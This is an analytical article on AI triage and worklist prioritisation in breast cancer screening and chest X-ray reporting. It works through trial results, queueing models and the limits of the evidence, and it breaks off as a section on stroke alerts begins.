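BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two radiologists each score both breasts from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or higher, the case goes to a consensus meeting, where two or three radiologists decide whether to recall the woman. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that in 2024, out of every 1,000 women screened, 72 went to consensus, 32 were recalled and about six had cancer.

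Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, are the most direct check on triage, because a woman harmed by too little reading goes home with a normal result. They also tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. Trials use them to calculate sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

### Sweden: one reader or two

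The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with a program called Transpara, which scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more. According to Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists recalled the women in the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false alarms.

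About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, so the average was 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial reported, and it resulted largely from where the investigators set the threshold. It was still unclear whether more cancers would be missed.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise.

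Under its protocol, the trial tested whether the new method was non-inferior, meaning worse by no more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, so the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20, and it did. To show that the program reduced interval cancers, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1.00.

Many headlines went further. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credited AI-assisted screening with "a 12% reduction in the rate of interval cancers". Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts, 82 cancers against 93. These counts don't establish that the program caused the difference, because with numbers this small, two groups that received identical screening would often differ by 11 or more. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true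 reduction of 12%.

A reduction in interval cancers is plausible. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a Swedish study in which researchers ran a program on mammograms taken before 429 interval cancers were diagnosed. They estimated that acting on the program's marks could have prevented 11% of these cancers at a threshold that recalled 4% of women, and 19% at one that recalled 10%.

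Non-inferiority is still a strong result here, because the aim was to reduce the reading workload without missing more cancers. Even at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, there would be about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. It may seem odd that sensitivity clearly rose when interval cancers did not clearly fall. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it:

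- with the program: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- without the program: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with the program would still have been 78%. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and it would be just as large even if some of those cancers were harmless.

Women in the program's group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. The largest difference was in the aggressive subtypes, with 27% fewer, but a rough confidence interval runs from about half as many to 8% more. The trial also tested only one program, in one country and on one type of mammography machine, as the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez told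 Science Media Centre Spain.

### Germany: a tag that readers can see

In the PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the results for 461,818 women at 12 German sites. A program made by Vara, a company that employs some of the study's authors, tagged 57% of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the program had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

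Radiologists decided for each examination whether to open it in the program's viewer or in their usual one. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the program's viewer, and in 59% of that group only one did.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, which is 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

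The adjustment was necessary because the tag had influenced which group an examination ended up in. Some radiologists worked quickly through the "normal" cases in the program's viewer, which had a separate tab for them, and then returned to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the program's viewer could not enlarge all four images together for much of the study, and because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had annotated images in the same software. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group, and the control group got more than its share of suspicious cases.

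Eisemann and colleagues had not anticipated this and had to replace their planned analysis. The new one accounted for the tag and for which radiologists had read the examination, and it gave most weight to readers who often used both viewers. This adjustment reversed the recall result. Without it, recall was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, and the detection rates were closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0. The researchers ran several checks on the method, including a placebo analysis that correctly found almost no effect, but the reversal still makes the recall result much less secure than one from a randomised trial.

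The median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged examination and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert. The software could record times only in the AI group, so both figures come from examinations read with the program. A plainly healthy breast is also quick to read with or without a tag. The figures therefore don't show how much time the tag saved, although Sossavi and colleagues describe the corresponding averages as a fall in reading time from 67 to 39 seconds.

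It is harder to tell whether the tag made radiologists miss cancers. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. Dividing these counts gives 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000, though Eisemann and colleagues did not compare the groups this way. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found 36 cancers in the AI group's tagged examinations instead of 20. This calculation does not adjust for who read the images, and the counts are small enough that chance could just about explain the gap.

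Automation bias could explain the 16 missing cancers, although radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the tagged women (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), so they were not simply accepting every tag. Selection is another possible explanation, because radiologists saw the tag before choosing a viewer, and some may have preferred their usual software for tagged cases that worried them. Interval cancers could help to distinguish between these explanations, since cancers that readers missed because of the tag should appear later among the tagged women. Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of follow-up. Even if all 16 cancers were real misses, they would amount to 0.06 per 1,000 women, far less than the overall gain of 1 per 1,000.

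The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recall would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have done 57% fewer readings. But if the tag made readers less attentive, this calculation understates how many cancers careful reading of those examinations could have found.

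### Spain: no reader at all

The AITIC trial in Córdoba tested a rule-out strategy in practice, in which the program classified low-scoring examinations as normal without any radiologist reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women. Every examination also went through ordinary double reading without the program.

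The trial used the same program as MASAI. No radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read each of the others with the program's support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the program ruled out 19,917 examinations, which cut the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768, or by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, or by 15.2%.

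Recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The non-inferiority margin was 5%, so the strategy failed on this measure. A larger trial would probably not have changed this result, since the lower end of the interval is above the margin.

The positive predictive values imply about 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers detected, so roughly one in seven of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same yield as the service's existing recalls. A service that considers its present recalls justified could reasonably accept these too, provided that it has the staff to assess the women and is willing to accept about 190 more false alarms for every 31,000 women screened.

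The results depended on the type of imaging. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast in thin layers, both stayed about the same. Ordinary reading found 11 cancers among the examinations the program had ruled out, and 9 of them were in tomosynthesis examinations. Per examination, these cancers were more than five times as common with tomosynthesis as with digital mammography.

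An earlier simulation on tomosynthesis images from Malmö, which Sossavi and colleagues include in their review, shows a similar weakness. The same version of the program ruled out about half of the examinations and missed 6 of 127 cancers. A service that uses both types of imaging should therefore test and set its rule-out threshold separately for each.

### How much of the gain comes from triage

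Triage cannot by itself uncover new cancers, so something else must explain the higher detection in all three studies. All three also gave radiologists detection support.

The counts from AITIC make it possible to separate the two:

| | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Found by ordinary double reading | 198 |
| Lost because nobody read the examination | −11 |
| Lost although two radiologists read it with the program's support | −13 |
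| Found only by radiologists with the program's support | +54 |
| Found by the program's strategy | 228 |

Triage alone would have reduced the number of cancers detected to 187, which is 5.6% fewer than with ordinary reading and slightly worse than the trial's 5% margin. Reading with support found 54 additional cancers and missed 13 that ordinary reading found, for a net gain of 41. Any two teams of radiologists will disagree on some cases, so part of both figures is ordinary variation, but that variation does not explain a difference this large. The supported readers comfortably met the break-even condition for triage, since they found more cancers in about a third of the examinations than unaided readers found in all of them.

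The same Spanish unit had earlier used the program only as support. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) covers a year in which two radiologists read every examination with the program's help. According to Sossavi and colleagues, the detection rate rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000 and recall from 5.4% to 6.1%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. But since both rates rose without triage, the result suggests that AITIC's extra recalls also came from the program's support.

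In PRAIM, radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert. The adjusted gain of 1 cancer per 1,000 women amounts to about 260 cancers in the AI group, so the alerts could account for roughly three-quarters of the gain. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught some of them. Of the 541 women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women. Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts they saw, and only follow-up can show how many of the women with rejected alerts had cancer.

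MASAI's published results don't allow a similar breakdown. The marks, the near-automatic recall of the top 1% and the radiologists' knowledge of the score could all have raised detection, and no group in the trial had triage without detection support.

A service that buys triage alone should therefore expect less reading work and slightly fewer cancers found, rather than the detection gains in these studies.

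### Triage compared with another reader

A program can also act as a reader. GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland, compared this role with triage on the same examinations. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) assessed 17 possible arrangements.

In one of them, which was live, senior radiologists reviewed every case that the program would have recalled but ordinary double reading had not. This extra reading was closer to the auditing model than to triage. The radiologists reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Radiologists dismissed over half of the false alarms by checking the woman's earlier mammograms, which the program did not use.

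The triage arrangements were simulations. In the most cautious kind, one radiologist read every examination without seeing the program's result, and the second reading was skipped if both the radiologist and the program considered it normal. The main results were these:

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Change in recalls | Change in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double reading | 106 | – | – |
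| Triage only | 106 | −12.2% | −37% |
| Additional reading only | 117 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Triage and additional reading | 117 | −0.8% | −31% |

Triage saved work, and the combined approach used part of the saved time for additional reading of cases where the program and the radiologists disagreed. This additional reading found the cancers. The saving is 31% if one radiologist makes each additional decision and 19% if three do.

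These figures apply only to women whose images the program could analyse. It excluded about a tenth of those it received, and a software fault kept another 4,992 women's images from reaching it. Simulation also cannot show whether the first radiologist would read differently after learning that there may be no second reader. De Vries and colleagues had no interval-cancer results yet, so they could not tell how many cancers both the program and the radiologists had missed.

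Sossavi and colleagues compared the arrangements across 13 studies. Their pooled ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, compare each use of a program with conventional reading:

| Use of the program | Cancer detection | Recalls | Initial readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 44–70% fewer |
| Independent reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | About 50% fewer |
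| Marks shown during ordinary reading | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | Unchanged |

Triage seems best for reducing workload, partly because using a program as an independent reader creates disagreements that somebody must resolve. In two of the simulations, the number of cases going to arbitration roughly quadrupled. But in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that tried this arrangement in practice, a radiologist and a program found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250, and the number of cases needing discussion fell by 21%. In London, however, Warren and colleagues found that arbitrators dismissed nearly all of the additional cancers that a program had flagged.

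The 11% fall in recalls with triage deserves more scepticism, because only one of the five pooled studies, MASAI, used the program in live screening. A simulation that skips low-risk examinations removes any false alarms that radiologists had raised in them, and usually doesn't add the recalls that the program's marks would have prompted. In the live trials, where radiologists were shown the marks, recalls rose by 8% in MASAI, possibly by chance, and by 15% in AITIC.

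*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that recalls fell by about a fifth after Danish screening introduced an AI program, while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women screened. This was another before-and-after comparison. Recalls also depend on the program's threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British screening programme where the manufacturer's threshold would have recalled 48% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13%, but an upgrade to the mammography machines' software then roughly tripled it.

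### What the saved reading is worth

Cutting readings by 44% reduces radiologists' total work by much less, because reading screening mammograms is a small part of their job. Hovda and colleagues estimate that it takes up only 9% of radiologists' time at Norwegian breast centres, or 6.5 of about 71 full-time posts. Replacing one of the two readers with a program would save 3.3 posts. But assessing a recalled woman takes about an hour, so if recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5% of women, the extra assessments would take more time than the program saved.

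By the same time estimates, the 39,834 readings saved in AITIC come to about 660 hours at one minute each, and the 220 additional recalls would use up a third of that. If the skipped examinations took only 39 seconds each, the average for tagged cases in PRAIM, the recalls would use up half. The service would still save time, but much less than one would expect from the 63.6% figure. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* similarly warns that the kind of tool tested in EDITH, the large English trial, will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

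A service can also use the score to send women whose mammograms look normal for a better test, rather than to withhold a reading. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI used a program to select the 6.9% of women with negative mammograms who had the highest predicted risk, and offered MRI scans to some of them. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the women who had MRI. MRI may find cancers that no rereading of the mammogram could, but it takes far more staff time per woman and may also find more harmless tumours.

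### Overdiagnosis and the limits of one round

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The woman gets surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, that cannot help her. Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so researchers have to look for overdiagnosis in totals across many patients.

The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. In PRAIM, detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and detection of invasive cancer from 4.8 to 5.2, so more than half of the extra cancers were DCIS. The increase in invasive cancer could be due to chance. In AITIC, detection of in situ cancers rose by 35% and of invasive ones by 10%. MASAI is more reassuring because sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in situ disease. Seven of GEMINI's 11 additional cancers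 were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade DCIS, the kind more likely to progress.

PRAIM also reported 29% lower detection of the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer in the AI group. This is hard to explain as a benefit, because using a program for the first time can't change how many such tumours women already have when they arrive for screening. Either radiologists missed some, the groups still differed after adjustment, or the gap reflects chance and missing records. The grade was missing for 5% of invasive cancers in the AI group and 2% in the control group.

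A single screening round can't distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. In MASAI, cancers found at screening and interval cancers together totalled about 420 in the group screened with AI and 355 in the group screened without it. Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours. Apart from chance, the 65 extra cancers must therefore be a mix of those that AI helped to find early and those that would never have caused symptoms.

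Suppose both groups now received identical screening for many years. If all 65 were early detections, the control group would gradually catch up as screening found its remaining tumours. If 20 were overdiagnosed, the gap would shrink to 20 and stay there. But if the control group also switched to the program, its radiologists would soon find harmless tumours too, and the comparison could no longer be used to measure overdiagnosis. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

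The 29% increase in cancer detection that MASAI found in its first round should shrink over time. The first round with a more sensitive method finds tumours that have been present for years as well as new ones, so many of the older tumours have already been found by the second round. A service should therefore not budget for 29% more cancers every year. A fall in detection in later rounds would be a good sign, provided that interval cancers did not rise.

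*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists unfinished randomised trials in Norway, the United States and Czechia with a combined 558,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that EDITH, another randomised trial, launched in November and will take three years to enrol its participants. England invites women for screening every three years, so EDITH's four years of follow-up should include another round for most participants. If the AI program finds dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer dangerous cancers in that round.

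## Moving urgent cases up the queue

Worklist prioritisation changes only the order in which clinicians read cases, so its main risk is that some patients wait longer, not that they miss an examination.

### How reordering shares out the waiting

Suppose six head scans are waiting, in order of arrival, and one radiologist spends ten minutes on each. Scans 2 and 6 show bleeding in the brain. The program correctly flags scan 6, flags scan 4 by mistake and misses scan 2.

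| Scan | Bleeding | Flagged | Wait in order of arrival | Wait with flagged scans first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 0 min | 20 min | +20 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 10 min | 30 min | +20 |
| 3 | No | No | 20 min | 40 min | +20 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 30 min | 0 min | −30 |
| 5 | No | No | 40 min | 50 min | +10 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | 50 min | 10 min | −40 |

The waits add up to 150 minutes in both orders, so any time one patient saves is added to other patients' waits. The patient with scan 6 waits 40 minutes less, while the patient with scan 2, who may be just as ill, waits 20 minutes longer. If only two scans had been waiting, a flag could have saved ten minutes at most. If the program had flagged all six, the order would have stayed the same.

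Real queues keep refilling. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, a paper from the FDA, model this with queueing theory. Scans arrive at random, reading times vary around an average *T*, and the radiologist interrupts an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. Traffic intensity, *ρ*, is the share of the radiologist's time that the incoming work takes up. With one radiologist and no program, the model gives

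average wait = *T* × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*).

Flagged scans wait as if they were the only scans in the queue. If the program flags a share *f* of scans, the same formula gives their average wait, with *ρ* × *f* in place of *ρ*. The average wait over all patients doesn't change, so unflagged patients wait longer.

Thompson and colleagues' main example has a prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 89% and an average reading time of ten minutes. Such a program flags 19% of scans. The formulas then give these average waits, in minutes:

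| Traffic intensity | No program | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | Saving for patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.1 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 80% | 40 | 1.8 | 49 | 36 |
| 90% | 90 | 2.1 | 111 | 82 |

The program saves almost no time when the department is quiet. The paper's text gives a saving of about 2 minutes at 30% traffic and about an hour at 80%. The second figure looks like a mistake, because the average wait is only 40 minutes and the paper's summary chart shows a saving of about 36 minutes.

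The gain also shrinks as the program flags more scans. At 80% traffic, flagged scans wait 1.8 minutes on average when they make up 19% of the total, 6.7 minutes when they make up half and 18 minutes when they make up four-fifths. In that last case, unflagged patients wait more than two hours.

Some of those unflagged patients have the disease. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a university hospital's X-ray queue in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* and warned that cases a program misses can wait dangerously long because they go to the end of the list. A simple safeguard is a maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the front regardless of its score.

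The average patient's wait depends more on reading speed than on the order of the queue. If a program cut the average reading from ten minutes to nine in the 80% clinic, traffic would fall to 72% and the average wait for all patients would fall from 40 minutes to 23. If it added half a minute to each reading, because radiologists had to check and dismiss its false alarms, the average wait would rise to 55 minutes. A hospital should therefore measure reading time separately from waiting time. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* does this for chest X-rays. The assisted radiologists in its comparison had both a sorted list and help writing the report.

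### How many cases to flag

Chest X-ray programs detect dozens of findings, and each hospital has to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the queue. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, tested three lists of priority findings in Greater Manchester. They ran a program on past X-rays from 1,282 people with lung cancer, and silently on 13,802 new X-rays requested by general practitioners (GPs).

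The last column below applies the queueing formulas to their results, again with ten-minute readings and 80% traffic:

| Findings that trigger a flag | X-rays flagged | Sensitivity for lung cancer | Average wait for a patient with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 90.8% | 5.0 min |
| 32 | 21.6% | 95.9% | 4.1 min |
| 41 | 37.9% | 97.3% | 5.9 min |

The middle list, which clinicians had refined by hand, does best in this calculation. The shortest list leaves too many cancers at the back of the queue, and the longest puts too many healthy people ahead of the cancers it catches. By Bramley and colleagues' estimates, going from 32 findings to 41 would flag about 2,250 more of the 13,802 X-rays to move two more cancers forward. The best list depends on traffic, though. At 50% traffic, the shortest list would give patients with cancer the lowest average wait.

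The sensitivities are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The cancer group included only patients whose original X-ray report had described an abnormality, so it left out tumours that radiologists had overlooked.

### LungIMPACT: a faster report and the same diagnosis

LungIMPACT tested whether moving chest X-rays up the reporting queue gets people with lung cancer diagnosed sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 X-rays that GPs requested at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. A program called qXR analysed all of them. On randomly chosen days, it also sent an alert to the worklist for each X-ray it judged abnormal, so that someone could report it at once.

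Whoever wrote the report could see the program's marks on every day of the trial. The two arms therefore differed in routing but not in informing, which makes LungIMPACT an unusually clean test of queue order. These were the median times from the X-ray:

| Time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
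| CT scan, for any reason | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan that the X-ray report had prompted | 7 days | 6 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

The difference in reporting time was statistically significant, but the other differences, including cancer stage at diagnosis, were not. The 53-day figure is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many CT scans unrelated to the X-ray.

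This is mostly because the time saved was small relative to the whole pathway. The report arrived 13 hours (0.54 days) sooner, which is 1.2% of a 46-day pathway. If the full 13 hours had carried through to the end, the median patient would have had a diagnosis after about 45.5 days.

A trial of this size could not have detected such a change. The investigators designed the trial to detect a ten-day reduction, and 558 people had lung cancer. The time to diagnosis with prioritisation was 0.98 times the time without it (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16), which is compatible with a diagnosis anywhere from about a week earlier to about a week later. Woznitza and colleagues call the absence of an effect conclusive, which is too strong for time to diagnosis alone. However, a 13-hour head start was unlikely to bring a large benefit unless the hospitals used those hours to do something different.

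Even the 13 hours may overstate the benefit of prioritisation. Reordering a queue shouldn't shorten the average wait, yet the median and both quartiles of reporting time were lower on prioritised days. The slowest quarter of reports may have become slower, or flagged X-rays may have overtaken those of patients outside their own arm. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from prioritised and ordinary days must often have been in the same backlog, where a flagged X-ray from Tuesday could delay an unflagged one from Monday.

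England's lung cancer pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Hospitals in the trial did 477 CT scans within 72 hours of the X-ray, 241 after X-rays on prioritised days and 236 after X-rays on ordinary days. They did only 172 on the same day as the X-ray, 88 on prioritised days and 84 on ordinary days. A patient whose report takes 34 hours has already gone home and has to come back for the scan. Woznitza says in an announcement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study, "The bottleneck isn’t the reporting; it’s everything that happens next". The later steps include telling the patient, booking the scan, finding a clinic slot and holding the specialists' meeting.

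*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with radiologists, radiographers and other staff at the five trusts before and after the program arrived. Staff thought the triage function worked, but how useful they found its alerts varied with their department's workload, as the queueing model would predict.

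### Where the program and the radiologist disagreed

LungIMPACT also found that the program and the report differed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. This is not an error rate for either of them, because the two could agree about a suspicious mass and still differ over whether the heart was enlarged, and the person writing the report had already seen the program's marks.

Expert readers reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays and found something actionable in 4,994, or 19%. The trial's abstract gives 23.9%, which matches the data only if the 1,756 unreviewed X-rays count as actionable. The reviewers suspected lung cancer in 672 cases, and 232 of those patients were diagnosed with it during follow-up. Most of the remaining actionable findings were minor enough for a GP to handle.

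Among the people with lung cancer, the wait depended strongly on who had called the X-ray abnormal:

| X-ray reading | Patients with lung cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and program both abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Radiologist abnormal, program normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Radiologist normal, program abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Both normal | 33 | 177 days |

The 53 patients in the third row waited 68 days longer than those in the first. If someone had acted on the program's result and all 53 had been diagnosed as quickly as the first group, that would have saved about 3,600 patient-days (53 × 68, using medians as a rough guide). Moving all 503 program-positive cancers forward by 13 hours would save about 270 patient-days, even if no later delays reduced the gain.

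Much of the larger figure may be unachievable. "Abnormal" here means any finding, so the program may have marked something other than the tumour, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made a mistake. Catching these patients would also mean rechecking thousands of X-rays. Reviewers rejected the program's finding of an opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, in 11,284 of the disagreements. But a hospital with spare reporting time would probably help more people by rechecking a well-chosen subset of these X-rays, as in the auditing model, than by using triage to reorder the queue.

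### When the patient is still in the building

An earlier trial by members of the same team, done without an algorithm, shows that faster reports can speed up diagnosis when the hospital acts on them immediately. In some sessions at a London hospital, a radiographer reported the X-ray on the spot and could send the patient directly for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in those sessions and 63 days in the others.

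Radiographers in the comparison sessions reported within 24 hours, so immediate reporting brought the report forward by about a day at most, but the diagnosis came a month sooner. Most of the gain must have come from the CT scan and whatever followed from it. The difference was statistically significant, but only 49 people in the trial had lung cancer, so the true gain could be much smaller than 31 days.

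In LungIMPACT, each hospital followed its own procedure for immediate review in both arms. Woznitza and colleagues considered requiring an immediate review of every flagged X-ray, but decided against it because that would test a change of pathway rather than the prioritisation. That is a fair reason, but it means nobody has yet tested the combination most likely to work in lung cancer, which is an algorithm that picks out patients and a same-day scan for those patients.

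*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a San Francisco hospital moved high-risk women up the queue in breast screening. Radiologists there normally read screening mammograms after the women have left. The hospital used a program called Mirai, which estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to have breast cancer within a year. On one or two days a week, the hospital offered women with the highest scores an immediate reading and, if the mammogram looked suspicious, further imaging during the same visit. Women with equally high scores on other days followed the usual route and served as controls.

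The program flagged 525 of 4,145 women, or 12.7%. Of the 115 flagged on the special days, 100 agreed to take part. These were the median times from the mammogram:

| Time from mammogram to | Flagged women offered fast assessment | Flagged women on ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening result | 13 minutes | 192 minutes |
| Completed diagnostic imaging | 1.3 hours | 853 hours (about 36 days) |
| Biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |

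Faster reading of the mammograms saved three hours. Doing the next test before the woman went home saved the other 35 days. A hospital that had only moved the flagged mammograms to the front of the radiologist's queue might well have saved no more than three hours.

These results come from few patients. In the fast group, 13 women had a biopsy and six had cancer, while 37 controls had a biopsy and ten had cancer. The special days were not chosen at random, because they depended on when a research coordinator was available. Another source of bias is that the fast group left out eight women who declined and five whom the coordinator couldn't reach in time, whereas the control group included every flagged woman, even those who could not have stayed. One of the 15 flagged women who did not take part had cancer. These problems could not plausibly explain the difference between 36 days and an hour,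 but they make the smaller differences between the groups hard to interpret.

One of those differences is that radiologists recalled 31% of the women in the fast group and 21.5% of the controls, which is about ten more women than they would have recalled at the controls' rate. Chance or consent might explain the gap, but the program's selection doesn't, because both groups had scored above the same threshold. Chung and colleagues suggest two other causes: the radiologists knew that the program had put the women in the fast group forward, although they did not see the scores, and these women were still there, so more imaging did not require another appointment.

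The second cause would be a sensible response, because under the risk rule a less burdensome examination justifies a lower threshold. About 19% of the recalled women in the fast group had cancer, compared with 11% of the recalled controls, so there is no sign that the extra recalls were wasted. But this is weak evidence, because there were only six cancers in one group and ten in the other.

Fast assessment did not measurably delay the women who weren't flagged. They waited a median of 166 minutes for their results on days with fast assessment and 153 minutes on ordinary days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program had moved only about a tenth of the women forward, and the radiologists could postpone an immediate reading when they were too busy.

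### When the flagged share doubles

Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence*, had tested the same idea in a randomised trial with a final sample of 855 women. The average time to further imaging fell by 25%, from 25.6 days to about 19, and the average time to a diagnosis by biopsy fell by 30%, from 56 days to 39. These reductions are smaller than those in San Francisco mainly because they are averages over everyone in the experimental group who needed more tests, including women the program had not selected. Such averages are more useful than the San Francisco figures to a service deciding whether to adopt the scheme.

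According to Chung and colleagues, the program in that trial flagged 29% of women, although its designers had set the threshold on past mammograms to select 14%. The San Francisco threshold selected 12.7%, much closer to its target of 10%.

The San Francisco hospital screens about 31 women a day and can usually fit in up to two unplanned diagnostic examinations. At the doubled share of 12.7%, the program would flag about four women a day. If radiologists recalled 31% of those flagged, an average of 1.2 women a day would need same-day imaging. If recalls occurred independently, more than two women would need it on roughly one day in eight.

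At 29%, the program would flag nine women a day. Radiologists in Friedewald and colleagues' trial recalled 33 of 131 flagged women, or 25%, which would mean an average of 2.3 same-day examinations a day. On about two days in five, more than two women would need a same-day examination. The actual completion rates fit this pattern. In San Francisco, 84% of recalled women had their imaging the same day, compared with 73% in the earlier trial.

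*Risk-Stratified Screening*, a simulation study of mammography appointments, identifies this daily variation as a barrier to same-day assessment because the numbers of staff and rooms are fixed. A clinic should therefore choose a threshold that works on busy days as well as average ones.

### Stroke alerts

In the most treatable kind of severe stroke, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot by threading a device through an artery, usually from the groin, in a procedure called thrombectomy. Delay does far more harm in these strokes than in cancer. According to a meta-analysis that Thompson and colleagues cite, for every hundred patients treated 15 minutes sooner, about four more end up with less disability.

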